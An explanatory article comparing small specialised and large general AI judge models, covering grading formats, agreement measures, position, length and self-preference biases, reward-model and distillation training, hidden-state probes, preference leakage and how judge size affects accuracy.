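# Small Specialised Judge Models and Large General Ones for Grading AI Outputs: Accuracy, Interpretability and Drift

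## What judge models are and how they differ

A judge model, or judge, is an AI model that scores or compares the outputs of other models. Developers use judges to decide whether a new version of a chatbot is better than the old one, to rank models on leaderboards, and to guide training. Most judges are large language models, and researchers call using them this way "LLM-as-a-judge".

A general judge is an all-purpose language model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, that receives its grading instructions in a prompt and has had no special training in grading. A specialised judge has been trained on grading data. One common type, the reward model, gives each answer a single number and is usually trained on pairs of answers in which people marked the one they preferred. General judges tend to be large, and many are available only through an API, which lets customers send text to a model on a company's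 servers. Specialised judges tend to be small enough to run on one's own machines. The choice between them depends on how accurately each one grades, how many kinds of task it can handle, whether people can find out why it gave a score, and whether it will give the same answer the same score next year.

### Why open-ended answers need a judge

Some outputs need no judge because a program can check them, for example by marking a multiple-choice answer or running code against tests. A travel blog post about Hawaii can't be checked this way, because there are many possible good posts and they may share few words. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) includes writing such a post among its tasks for chatbots.

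Older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words that an output shares with a reference text. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) reports that these metrics perform poorly on stories and instructional texts. *Prometheus 2* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024) explains that a good answer gets a bad score if it differs from the reference. Simple matching can fail even on short factual answers. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had nine models answer 400 trivia questions. A program that accepted only exact matches with a listed answer agreed with human graders 26 percentage points less often than the humans agreed with one another. Human grading remains the standard, but it is slow and costs money. Zheng and colleagues paid their graders $20 for every 20 questions.

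### Grading one answer and grading a pair

One question in Zheng and colleagues asked for three examples of how bond purchases by the US Federal Reserve affect daily life. LLaMA-13B, an early open model, gave three nearly identical lines about increasing the money supply. Vicuna-13B, a chatbot built from it, described effects on interest rates, prices and jobs.

In pairwise grading, the judge sees the question with two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In one study, GPT-4 picked Vicuna's answer over LLaMA's and explained that LLaMA's was repetitive and lacked clear examples. In pointwise grading, the judge sees only one answer. Under the same study's pointwise prompt, the judge gives a short explanation and then a rating from 1 to 10. Given only the LLaMA answer, it might note the repetition and give a 2, for example.

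Kim and colleagues write the two formats as functions in *Prometheus 2*. With *i* for the instruction, *r* for a response, *a* for a reference answer and *e* for the evaluation criteria, pointwise grading is

$$f_{\text{direct}}: (i, r, a, e) \mapsto (v, s), \quad s \in \{1,2,3,4,5\}$$

where *v* is the written feedback and *s* the score. Pairwise grading takes two responses and returns feedback and a choice:

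$$f_{\text{pair}}: (i, r_m, r_n, a, e) \mapsto (v, s), \quad s \in \{m, n\}$$

The criteria *e* are the rubric, which in the pointwise version also describes what each score from 1 to 5 means. Many judges work without the reference answer, the feedback, or both.

Pairwise grading can pick up small differences, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models (nine models make 36 pairs). Pointwise grading scales better and suits work that needs an absolute mark. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) gives educational feedback and reward modelling as examples. However, Zheng and colleagues expected absolute scores to fluctuate more than pairwise results when the judge model changes, which would make pointwise grading less reliable for comparisons over time.

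### Measuring how good a judge is

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match a trusted label, which may be a human preference or something verifiable, such as the correct result of a sum. When the labels are human, researchers often call this share agreement, and it depends heavily on what they count. On the opening questions of MT-Bench, the question set that Zheng and colleagues introduced, GPT-4's pairwise verdicts agreed with those of human experts 66% of the time. Agreement rose to 85% when the researchers excluded ties and verdicts that changed with the order of the answers, which left 859 of 1,343 votes. Random guessing would score 33% on the first measure and 50% on the second.

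The experts agreed with one another 63% and 81% of the time, so GPT-4 seems to agree with people more often than they agree with each other. Part of the difference comes from how agreement is counted. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three pairs of people agrees, but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people.

Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

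Here $p_o$ is how often the two graders actually agree, and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by luck alone. Suppose a judge and a person each call 80% of answers good. By chance they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68% of cases, so if they agree on 80%, kappa is only 0.375. If each instead called half the answers good, the same 80% agreement would give a kappa of 0.60. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reports a real case close to the second, with raw agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) uses a conventional scale that labels values from 0.41 to 0.60 moderate and from 0.61 to 0.80 substantial. Thakur and colleagues, citing well-documented theoretical problems with kappa, replaced it with Scott's pi, a closely related measure that serves the same purpose. In their trivia test, Llama-3 8B agreed with people well over 80%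 of the time but had a pi of only 0.59.

Rank correlation measures whether the judge puts things in the same order as people do. Spearman's version runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical one. A judge can have a high rank correlation and still give wrong scores. Thakur and colleagues found that Mistral 7B, a small model with a mediocre pi of 0.66, ranked the nine models almost exactly as people did, with a correlation of 0.98. They compare such a judge to a very strict teacher who marks everybody down but leaves the order of the class intact. A judge's severity is how harshly it scores on average, apart from how it ranks.

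Which measure matters depends on how the judge is used. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, reports several measures because a judge that is consistently too strict can correlate closely with human graders and still fail answers they would pass. High rank correlation is also easier to reach when the systems being compared differ widely in quality. Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, point out that practitioners more often need to distinguish between a few strong systems of similar quality.

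### Common biases

A judge can be reliable, meaning it gives the same result on repetition, without being valid, meaning it measures what its users meant to measure. When Zheng and colleagues added three worked examples to GPT-4's prompt, the share of its verdicts that were unchanged when the answers were reordered rose from 65% to 77.5%, but its agreement with people stayed about the same.

This sensitivity to order is called position bias. When GPT-4 compared two answers on business etiquette in Japan, it judged whichever came first to be more detailed. The usual remedy is to ask twice with the order swapped and count a win only if both verdicts match. Pointwise grading against a reference answer needs a similar precaution. Han and colleagues run two prompts, one with the answer first and one with the reference first, and average the scores.

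Newer judges still show position bias. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, found that verdicts stayed the same after the answers were swapped in 64.8% of comparisons on average. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), where the judges had to pick a winner, the share of verdicts reversed by swapping ranged from 24% for GPT-OSS-120b to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. Such rates are hard to compare across studies because position matters most when the two answers are about equally good. The direction of the bias also varies. The early judges mostly favoured the first answer, but *BayesJudge* (2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favoured the second and DeepSeek-V4-Flash had almost no preference for either position.

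Length bias, or verbosity bias, is a preference for longer answers whether or not they are better. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing lists and padded each with a rephrased copy of its own items. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 8.7% of the time. Estimates of how much bias remains vary by test. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured very small length effects in all 21 judges it audited on MT-Bench, about a tenth the size of those reported for 2023-era judges. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, padded answers with harmless stock text and recorded a bias rate of roughly 0.13 even in their less susceptible judges. In *PRIMEAPE*, the judges chose the longer answer in 64.9% of comparisons and people did so in 60.2%, but longer answers often contain more, so the gap does not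 measure the effect of length alone.

The third common bias is self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs. It is hard to measure because a strong model's answers may be better. Zheng and colleagues saw GPT-4 give itself a win rate 10% higher than people did, and could not tell whether this was bias. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) defines self-preference more strictly, as the excess probability that a judge favours its own inferior answer over a similarly inferior answer from another model. Judges can also favour the outputs of related models. In *PRIMEAPE*, nine of twelve pairings of a judge with a related model showed an advantage of 5.2 to 11 percentage points, the largest when GPT-5 graded an older GPT-4.

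Judge models can favour their own answers even when they aren't told who wrote them. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did when the names were hidden. Showing the names slightly weakened the effect. One possible explanation comes from *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024), which found that judges give higher marks than people do to text they find predictable (low perplexity), whoever wrote it.

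### From GPT-4 to fine-tuned judges

*AgentJudgeBench* (2026) credits MT-Bench, published in June 2023, with establishing the practice of using language models as judges. MT-Bench has 80 two-turn questions, and Zheng and colleagues checked GPT-4's verdicts on them against about 3,000 expert votes. As a cheaper alternative, they also trained Vicuna-13B on 20,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous chatbots. Excluding ties, it agreed with users 85.5% of the time, compared with 87% for GPT-4, according to an appendix to the paper. *PandaLM* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2023), published the same month, presented a fine-tuned judge as a private and repeatable substitute for closed models, because evaluation through an API could leak data and companies did not document how their models changed. JudgeLM, Auto-J and Prometheus followed. *Prometheus* (Kim, Shin and colleagues,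 2023) introduced a 13-billion-parameter judge that accepts rubrics written by its users. It criticised closed models for "uncontrolled versioning" and for their price, which was over $2,000 to grade four models on 1,000 items with GPT-4. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) compared these four fine-tuned judges, three of which still depended on closed models because they had learned from verdicts that GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 supplied.

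### Four properties that come apart

The phrase "small specialised judge" usually also implies open weights and interpretability. Size is the number of parameters, or weights, which are the numerical values a model acquires in training. Specialisation is training on grading data. If a model has open weights, anyone can download it, keep it and rerun it. Interpretability is how well a person can find out why the judge gave a verdict. None of these four properties guarantees another, as the judges in the table show. Han and colleagues tested the general judges, and Kim and colleagues tested the specialised ones.

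| Judge | Size | Specialised for grading | Weights | What a user can examine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Undisclosed, large | No | Closed | Written explanation |
| GPT-4o-mini | Undisclosed, sold as small | No | Closed | Written explanation |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | No | Open | Written explanation and weights |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | No | Open | Written explanation and weights |
| Prometheus 2 | 7 billion, or a mixture of eight 7-billion experts | Yes | Open | Written feedback and weights |
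| UltraRM | 13 billion | Yes, a reward model | Open | A score and weights |
| PairRM | 0.4 billion | Yes, pairwise | Open | A preference and weights |

A judge model's size does not determine how much control its users have over it. Llama 3.1 405B is as large as many closed judges, yet anyone with enough hardware can keep a copy permanently. GPT-4o-mini is small and cheap, but its users have no more control over it than over GPT-4. Specialised judges can also be large. Wang and colleagues trained versions of PandaLM with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters. For closed models, "small" refers to price, since the companies seldom publish parameter counts.

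Interpretability is the property that least fits the usual division between small specialised judges and large general ones. PairRM, the smallest judge discussed here, returns a preference without reasons, while GPT-4 can write a paragraph explaining its verdict. But that explanation may not describe the computation that produced the verdict, and someone has to analyse a model's weights before they can help explain its verdicts.

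### The case for small judges

The argument for a small, open, specialised judge has five premises.

1. Closed judges change. A company can replace the model behind an API name, and *ExpertLongBench* (2025) lists unannounced updates, next to cost and privacy, among its reasons for seeking an alternative to GPT-4o.
2. The change alters results. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports that moving from one version of Mistral Small to the next replaced 59% of the research proposals that the judge had placed in its top 30%. The proposals themselves stayed the same.
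3. Users can keep a small open judge fixed. They store the weights and rerun them. Open weights make this possible, and small size makes it cheap.
4. A small judge is accurate enough. In *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of factual questions with lists as answers, judges as small as 4 billion parameters ranked models almost exactly as a 120-billion-parameter judge did.
5. Users can inspect it. They can study its weights and, where the developers publish them, its training data. Kim and colleagues give the lack of such transparency in closed models as a reason for building *Prometheus 2*.

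It follows that anyone who wants to compare this year's scores with last year's should grade with a small judge and hold its weights.

### The case for general judges

The opposing argument has three premises.

1. Hard outputs need a capable grader. One of the problems in Zheng and colleagues asks for the price of five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45. The total is $280, and the two answers on offer were $115 and $295. GPT-4, as judge, added 100, 90 and 90, wrote down 295 and declared the second answer correct, although it solved the problem when asked separately. A grader unable to do the sum at all would have even less to go on.
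2. New rubrics need a flexible grader. A general judge takes a new rubric or format through its prompt. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-4 graded well in both the pairwise and the pointwise format, while fine-tuned judges did best in the format of their own training.
3. Newer models grade better. In *Reliability without Validity*, kappa rises from 0.309 for GPT-4o to 0.487 for GPT-4.1 and 0.606 for GPT-5.4.

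On this view, an evaluator should use the strongest general model available and switch when a better one appears. Those who favour small judges consider such switching a source of error.

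## How a small judge learns from preference data

A small judge gets its standards from training data. Developers can train a model to return a number, train it to write out a verdict, or leave it unchanged and fit a simple classifier to its internal activity. Each method needs different data, and most rely on a larger model at some stage.

### Training a reward model

To train a reward model, developers first collect two answers to each prompt, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". The label may come from a person, but *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) notes that a prompted language model can supply it instead or as well. If the answers are checkable, a program can assign the labels.

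Developers then convert a language model into a reward model, which scores text. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, its hidden state. The output layer normally converts the final hidden state into a probability for each possible next token. Developers replace this layer with a linear head, which multiplies each number in the last token's final hidden state by a learned weight and adds up the results to give a single number, the reward. The survey *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives reward model sizes from 350 million parameters, for a model built on the text encoder DeBERTa-v3-large, to 70 billion.

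The training objective comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons. It assumes that every item has a hidden strength and that item *i* beats item *j* with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $e^r$, where *r* is the reward, gives the probability that the chosen answer $y_c$ beats the rejected answer $y_r$ for prompt *x*:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

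The loss, which training tries to make small, is the negative logarithm of that probability:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

Suppose the model scores the chosen answer 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the model predicts a 69% chance that the annotator would make that choice, and the loss is 0.37. If the annotator had chosen the other answer, the predicted chance of that choice would be 31%, and the loss would be 1.17.

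Training raises the chosen answer's reward and lowers the rejected one's in proportion to $1 - \sigma(\text{gap})$, where the gap is the chosen answer's reward minus the rejected one's. This factor is 0.69 when the gap is −0.8, 0.31 when it is 0.8, and only 0.02 when it is 4. The model therefore learns most from the pairs it gets wrong, which include some mislabelled pairs.

The predicted probability that one answer is preferred to another depends only on the gap between their rewards. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Nathan Lambert's textbook, points out that adding the same constant to every reward changes none of the probabilities. Rewards of 101.2 and 100.4 give the same 69% as rewards of 1.2 and 0.4. A reward of 1.2 therefore means nothing by itself, and a pass mark chosen for one reward model can't be carried over to another.

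The standard loss also ignores how strongly the annotator preferred the chosen answer. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin from the gap in reward between the two answers, so that a clear preference required a larger gap. It dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing benefits. When annotators rank several answers to one prompt, the resulting pairs overlap heavily. Four answers, for example, make six pairs. If these pairs are scattered through the training data, the model tends to overfit, or memorise details that don't carry over to new prompts. To avoid this, OpenAI grouped the pairs from each prompt together when training InstructGPT.

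Developers also usually go through the data only once, for fear of overfitting. This may be too cautious. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models in a controlled comparison, and eight of the best eighteen had gone through the data twice.

The choice of starting model also matters. Malik and colleagues found that abilities from earlier training appeared to carry over. Their reward models built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, which is strong at mathematics, judged mathematical answers better than their 70-billion-parameter Llama-based ones. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) warns that a reward model may also amplify signals in its starting model that are unrelated to quality.

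### Training a judge to write its verdict

A reward model gives no reasons, but other specialised judges write an explanation before their verdict. Developers train these judges in three main ways, all of which start from a question, two answers and the correct verdict. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes what each method needs.

In supervised fine-tuning, a larger model called the teacher writes judgements of these pairs. Developers keep the judgements that reach the correct verdict and train the small model to reproduce them token by token. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also uses the teacher's incorrect judgements. Each training example contains one judgement with the correct verdict and one with the wrong one, and training makes the first more likely relative to the second. The loss has the same form as the Bradley-Terry loss,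 but it replaces the reward with how much more likely the judge has become to write a given judgement since training began.

In reinforcement learning, the small model writes its own judgements and receives a reward of 1 when the verdict matches the correct one and 0 otherwise. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) describes this as the dominant method. *J1* (2025), an influential recipe, also rewards verdicts that stay the same when the order of the answers is swapped. The weakness of rewarding outcomes is that every token in a judgement gets the same credit, so a correct verdict reached for a bad reason earns the full reward.

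| Method | Data for each example | Source of the written judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Prompt, chosen answer, rejected answer | None needed |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Question, answers, a judgement with the correct verdict | Usually a teacher |
| DPO | Question, answers, one correct and one incorrect judgement | Usually a teacher |
| Reinforcement learning | Question, answers, correct verdict | The small judge itself |

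One direct comparison suggests that a small model may need a teacher before reinforcement learning, although reinforcement learning looks like a way to do without one. In *Beyond Correctness*, de Oliveira, Gwinnutt and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to judge biomedical answers. They made their pairs by damaging known correct answers according to fixed rules, such as changing a number in a clinical calculation or deleting a detail extracted from a trial report. A program could then work out which answer in each pair was better, so they needed neither human graders nor a teacher for the verdicts.

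The researchers tried supervised fine-tuning on about 48,000 judgements by Claude Opus 4.6, reinforcement learning on about 27,000 pairs, and fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. The combination did best, choosing the better answer 81% of the time on average. Reinforcement learning alone left the model 6 percentage points worse than before training. The study covers only one starting model, because the researchers' attempts with Qwen models produced too many badly formatted judgements to report, but *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) reports a similar result. Judges that first learned from a teacher's reasoning showed less bias after reinforcement learning than judges that first learned from labels alone, and the choice of teacher noticeably changed the result.

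Some methods rely less on the teacher. *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (2025) has the model being trained write several judgements of each example, keeps those that match the known verdict, and repeats the process over millions of samples. Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, also use the small model's own explanations when they lead to the right verdict, and a teacher's only when they don't.

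The method still needs large models to write and check contrasting examples. For each labelled answer, DeepSeek-V3.2 writes a near-copy that should receive the opposite label. If the original meets a safety criterion, the copy should fail it while keeping the same topic, length and style. DeepSeek-R1 then checks the pair in both orders. The contrast shows the small judge which difference decides the label. Across six yes-or-no criteria, adding these pairs raised the average F1 score of Qwen3-8B from 87.9 to 90.4. (F1 combines the share of a judge's assigned labels that are correct with the share of cases deserving the label that it finds. A perfect score is 100.) The model scored 74.5 before any of this training, so most of the gain came from the ordinary labelled examples.

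### Reading a score from hidden states

The third route leaves the small model's weights unchanged. It uses a probe, a simple classifier that predicts something from a model's hidden states, in this case a grade. The idea is that a small model's hidden states may contain the information that an answer is bad even when the model fails to write a sensible assessment of it.

*Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a system called INSPECTOR. Llama-3-8B answered questions from GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH (competition mathematics) and GPQA (graduate-level science). A large model, DeepSeek-V3, scored each answer from 1 to 5 on five aspects: consistency with the question, logic, informativeness, fluency and factual accuracy. The researchers then gave a small model the same grading prompt and recorded its hidden states at every layer. They combined these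 states across the tokens (averaging usually worked best), compressed the result to 50 numbers, and fitted simple classifiers such as logistic regression to predict DeepSeek-V3's score.

The probes graded far better than the same small models did when prompted for a grade. With Qwen3-1.7B, the probes separated good answers (4 or 5) from the rest with an average F1 of 81% over the five aspects and three datasets, compared with 52% for the model's written grades. For the exact score, the probes averaged 53% and the written grades 18%. The probes were also used to choose training data, and a chatbot trained on the answers they rated highly did about as well as one trained on DeepSeek-V3's selection.

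The test sets were small, which is a reason for some caution about these numbers. The researchers discarded examples until all five scores were as rare as the rarest one. DeepSeek-V3 gave the lowest fluency score to only 17 GSM8K answers, so this left 85 examples, 17 of them for testing.

The probes also transferred poorly. When Li, Zhang and colleagues fitted them on one mathematics dataset and tested them on the other, F1 for the good-or-not decision fell to between 24% and 63%, averaging 46%. On data balanced in this way, a classifier that labelled every answer bad would score 45%. The original scores on those two datasets ran from 72% to 93%, although the paper describes the transferred results as comparable. A user would probably have to fit a new probe for each kind of question.

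INSPECTOR treats DeepSeek-V3's scores as the correct answers, so its results show only how well a probe imitates DeepSeek-V3. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) gives evidence that probes can also match human ratings. Its probes, which used a few dozen features extracted from two judges' hidden states, predicted expert ratings of summaries better than the judges' own scores did in seven of eight cases. On fluency, the judges' written scores went in the opposite direction to the experts' ratings, while the probes agreed with the experts. This supports the basic idea behind INSPECTOR, but these probes had to be trained on expert ratings.

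### What a small judge inherits from its teacher

Once a small judge has been trained on a large model's grades, the user no longer has to call the large model every time. *SAGE* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter judge that learned from OpenAI's o3 how to grade search results and handles tens of millions of gradings a day. Using o3 would cost 92 times as much. The small judge would also keep working if OpenAI withdrew o3.

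However, the small judge still learns its teacher's standards. *How2Everything* (2026) gives enough detail to count the errors that a small judge shares with its teacher. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 73,000 examples labelled by GPT-5 to make How2Judge, which decides whether a set of instructions contains a failure serious enough to stop someone reaching the goal, such as leaving out a legally required waiting period. They then compared both models with the majority view of three people on 200 examples. GPT-5 agreed with the majority on 83.0% of the examples and How2Judge on 80.5%, and the two models agreed with each other on 90.5%.

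Because every label is a yes or a no, we can calculate how the errors overlap from these percentages. GPT-5 differed from the human majority on 34 examples. How2Judge gave the same answer as GPT-5 on 27 of them, matched the majority on the other 7, and made 12 errors that GPT-5 didn't. So it shared 27 of its 39 errors with GPT-5, its teacher. It might have made some of those 27 even with a different teacher, since hard examples can mislead any judge and the majority of three people can be wrong.

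Distillation trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher" model. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) found that a student may amplify a bias that remains in its teacher, although students were sometimes less biased.

Testing a small judge against its teacher can't reveal the mistakes it has learned from that teacher. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fine-tunes 1.7-billion-parameter judges on GPT-4o's verdicts and also uses GPT-4o's labels to measure their accuracy. A judge with a perfect score on that test would have reproduced GPT-4o's mistakes too. *SAGE* compares its small judge with human grades, which is a better test of whether the judge is right.

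A small judge trained to copy a teacher model also learns the teacher's grading as it was when the data was labelled. This helps keep scores comparable over time, but if the teacher's developer later corrects a fault in the teacher, the small judge keeps the fault until someone relabels the data and retrains the judge. A new rubric may also require new labels, and by then the developer may have changed or retired the teacher.

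This is less of a problem when the teacher model has open weights, because the user can go back to it for more labels. INSPECTOR's teacher, DeepSeek-V3, has open weights, but Li, Zhang and colleagues used it through DeepSeek's API under the name "deepseek-chat", which doesn't specify a version. Someone extending their dataset would need to find out which version produced the original scores.

A small judge therefore makes its user independent in running the judge, but not always in the standards it applies. Independence in those standards requires labels that came from people, from checks that a program can repeat, or from a teacher model that the user can keep.

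### Preference leakage

A shared teacher causes a different problem when the model being graded has also learned from it. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses its title term for the inflated scores a judge gives to a model trained on data from that judge or a related model. This differs from self-preference because the judge is grading another model's answers.

To measure the effect, the researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned separate copies of Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B on each set of answers. They then compared these students in pairs, with the models that had written the training data as judges. If $WR(i,j)$ is the win rate that judge *j* gives to the student of model *i*, the excess that judge *i* gives its own student is

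$$\frac{WR(i,i) - A}{A}, \qquad A = \frac{WR(i,i) + WR(i,j)}{2}$$

The preference leakage score averages this excess over the two judges. If each judge gives its own student 60% of the wins and the other judge's student 40%, the score is 20%.

With Mistral-7B as the student, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. The larger Qwen student showed the same pattern. The score has no human baseline and only detects disagreement between the two judges, so even with a near-zero score, GPT-4o and Llama could both have overrated both students if their preferences were similar.

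The effect weakened as the judge became less closely related to the model that wrote the training data. Li, Sun and colleagues started with the GPT-4o and Gemini pair and replaced each judge with another model from the same series, such as GPT-4 Turbo for GPT-4o. The score fell to 8.9%. With more distant members of the same families, it was 2.8%. The score stayed high, at 19.3% to 22.3%, when the model that wrote the training data had itself learned from the judge.

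Much of the effect seems to come from style. The judges were no better than chance at recognising their own students' answers, but a small text classifier could tell which of three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The score also depended on how the students learned. It was 23.6% when they copied the larger models' answers and 5.2% when they learned through DPO from the larger models' preferences between answers.

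A small judge trained on GPT-4o's outputs counts as related to GPT-4o under the paper's definition, so it might favour chatbots that learned from GPT-4o. The experiments didn't test this case directly, since all the judges were large general models. The low DPO figure gives some reason to expect less leakage in judges that learn only a teacher's labels than in judges that copy its written reasoning.

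As a partial check, *How2Everything* found that How2Judge, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus all ranked a set of GPT, Gemini and Claude models in the same order, even though How2Judge had learned from GPT-5. Its judges compare each answer with a reference procedure, which leaves less room for subjective preference, and Li, Sun and colleagues found the least leakage on questions with definite answers.

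A judge can also become related to the model it grades by training it. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), judges supplied the rewards for training other models to answer questions. On the training questions, a judge rewarded its own student's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. The student had kept the kinds of wrong answer that its judge accepted. A Llama model trained with a lenient Qwen judge then gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions, compared with 11 for a model trained with the correct answers. A developer who used the same judge for training and final evaluation would miss many of these errors.

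## How much a judge's size matters for accuracy

A large judge usually differs from a small one in more than size. It may also be newer, come from another developer or have been trained differently, and any of these could explain a difference in accuracy. Model families that come in several sizes, such as Alibaba's Qwen3, make it easier to isolate the effect of size. Qwen3 judges improve most up to about 4 billion parameters. Beyond that, the benefit of size depends on the task, especially on whether the judge is given the correct answer.

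### Grading with the correct answer supplied

In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested 16 general judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Two "student" models answered questions from eight datasets in mathematics, science and general reasoning. Each judge read the question, the student's reasoning and the correct answer (with a worked solution for mathematics), then decided whether the student was right. A program also decided this by comparing the student's final answer with the correct one, and a judge's accuracy is how often it agreed with the program.

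Each judge made 64,824 judgments with a limit of 10 tokens, enough for a one-word verdict, and another 64,824 with a limit of 8,192 tokens, enough to reason first. Microsoft's Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, was the most accurate, at 89.55% with one-word verdicts. Phi-4-mini, with 3.8 billion, came close at 88.22%.

Laddha and colleagues conclude that reliable automated evaluation doesn't require large proprietary models. However, they left such models out because of cost and reproducibility, so their results don't show how Phi-4 compares with a frontier judge. They also gave the judges the correct answer, which removes the hardest part of grading. If the reference answer is 40 minutes and the student wrote 50, the judge only has to compare the two. They acknowledge that grading without a reference is a different and harder task.

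Accuracy also looks high partly because the students were usually right. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they solved 95% and 82%, so a judge that called every answer correct would have scored about 89%, compared with over 98% for the best judges.

The same judges also scored open-ended work from 1 to 5. The researchers compared the scores for 1,600 summaries with those of human experts, and the scores for 80 MT-Bench conversations with those of two large open models, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.5-397B. The table shows the results for the Qwen3 judges. The first column is based on one-word verdicts, and the others show rank correlations.

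| Qwen3 judge | Right-or-wrong verdicts | Summaries, against experts | MT-Bench, against two large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 67.9% | 0.05 | −0.03 |
| 1.7 billion | 84.1% | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| 4 billion | 87.6% | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 8 billion | 89.0% | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| 14 billion | 89.5% | 0.49 | 0.55 |

The smallest judge could often tell a right answer from a wrong one, but its quality scores were almost unrelated to other graders' scores. Increasing judge size from 4 to 14 billion parameters raised the accuracy of right-or-wrong verdicts by only 2 percentage points and affected the quality scores more.

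The levelling-off in the first column may come partly from faulty labels. On ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Phi-4, Phi-4-mini and the two largest Qwen3 judges all scored about 88%. A judge that has the correct option letter only needs to compare it with the student's, so it is odd that four capable models levelled off at the same score. The program marks an answer incorrect if it can't find a final answer in the text, which could explain why 60% to 65% of the top three judges' errors were answers they accepted and the program had rejected. If so, the test can't separate the best judges, and a larger one would score only slightly higher.

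A judge's model family can matter more than its size. Qwen2.5-7B was 77.45% accurate with one-word verdicts, well below Phi-4-mini, which is about half as large. It scored 95.9% on mathematics but 58.7% on general reasoning. Its overall accuracy rose to 86.6% when it reasoned before giving a verdict.

Phi-4 came ninth on MT-Bench, with a correlation of 0.21, while Phi-4-Reasoning, a version of the same size trained to reason before answering, came first with 0.57. Phi-4's low correlation shows that it scored conversations differently from two large models, which could be wrong. On summaries, Phi-4 agreed with the human experts more closely than any other judge did, so it isn't necessarily a poor judge of open-ended work.

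### Human preferences and misleading answers

Yang and colleagues tested Qwen3 judges from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, along with several models from other families, including Zhipu's GLM-5.1. Some of the test questions had no single right answer. The test data included LLMBar, a set of 419 answer pairs designed to mislead judges, in which the better answer is the one that follows the instruction. It also included pairs from PandaLM and Chatbot Arena labelled with human preferences, and examples from Judge's Verdict that people scored on a three-level scale.

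| Test | Examples | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-32B | Best judge tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 419 | 46.3% | 67.8% | GLM-5.1, 90.0% |
| PandaLM | 894 | 77.9% | 76.9% | MiniMax-M2.7, 85.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | 1,997 | 62.5% | 68.8% | mimo-v2-pro, 74.2% |
| Judge's Verdict | 200 | 59.5% | 53.0% | GLM-5.1, 68.0% |

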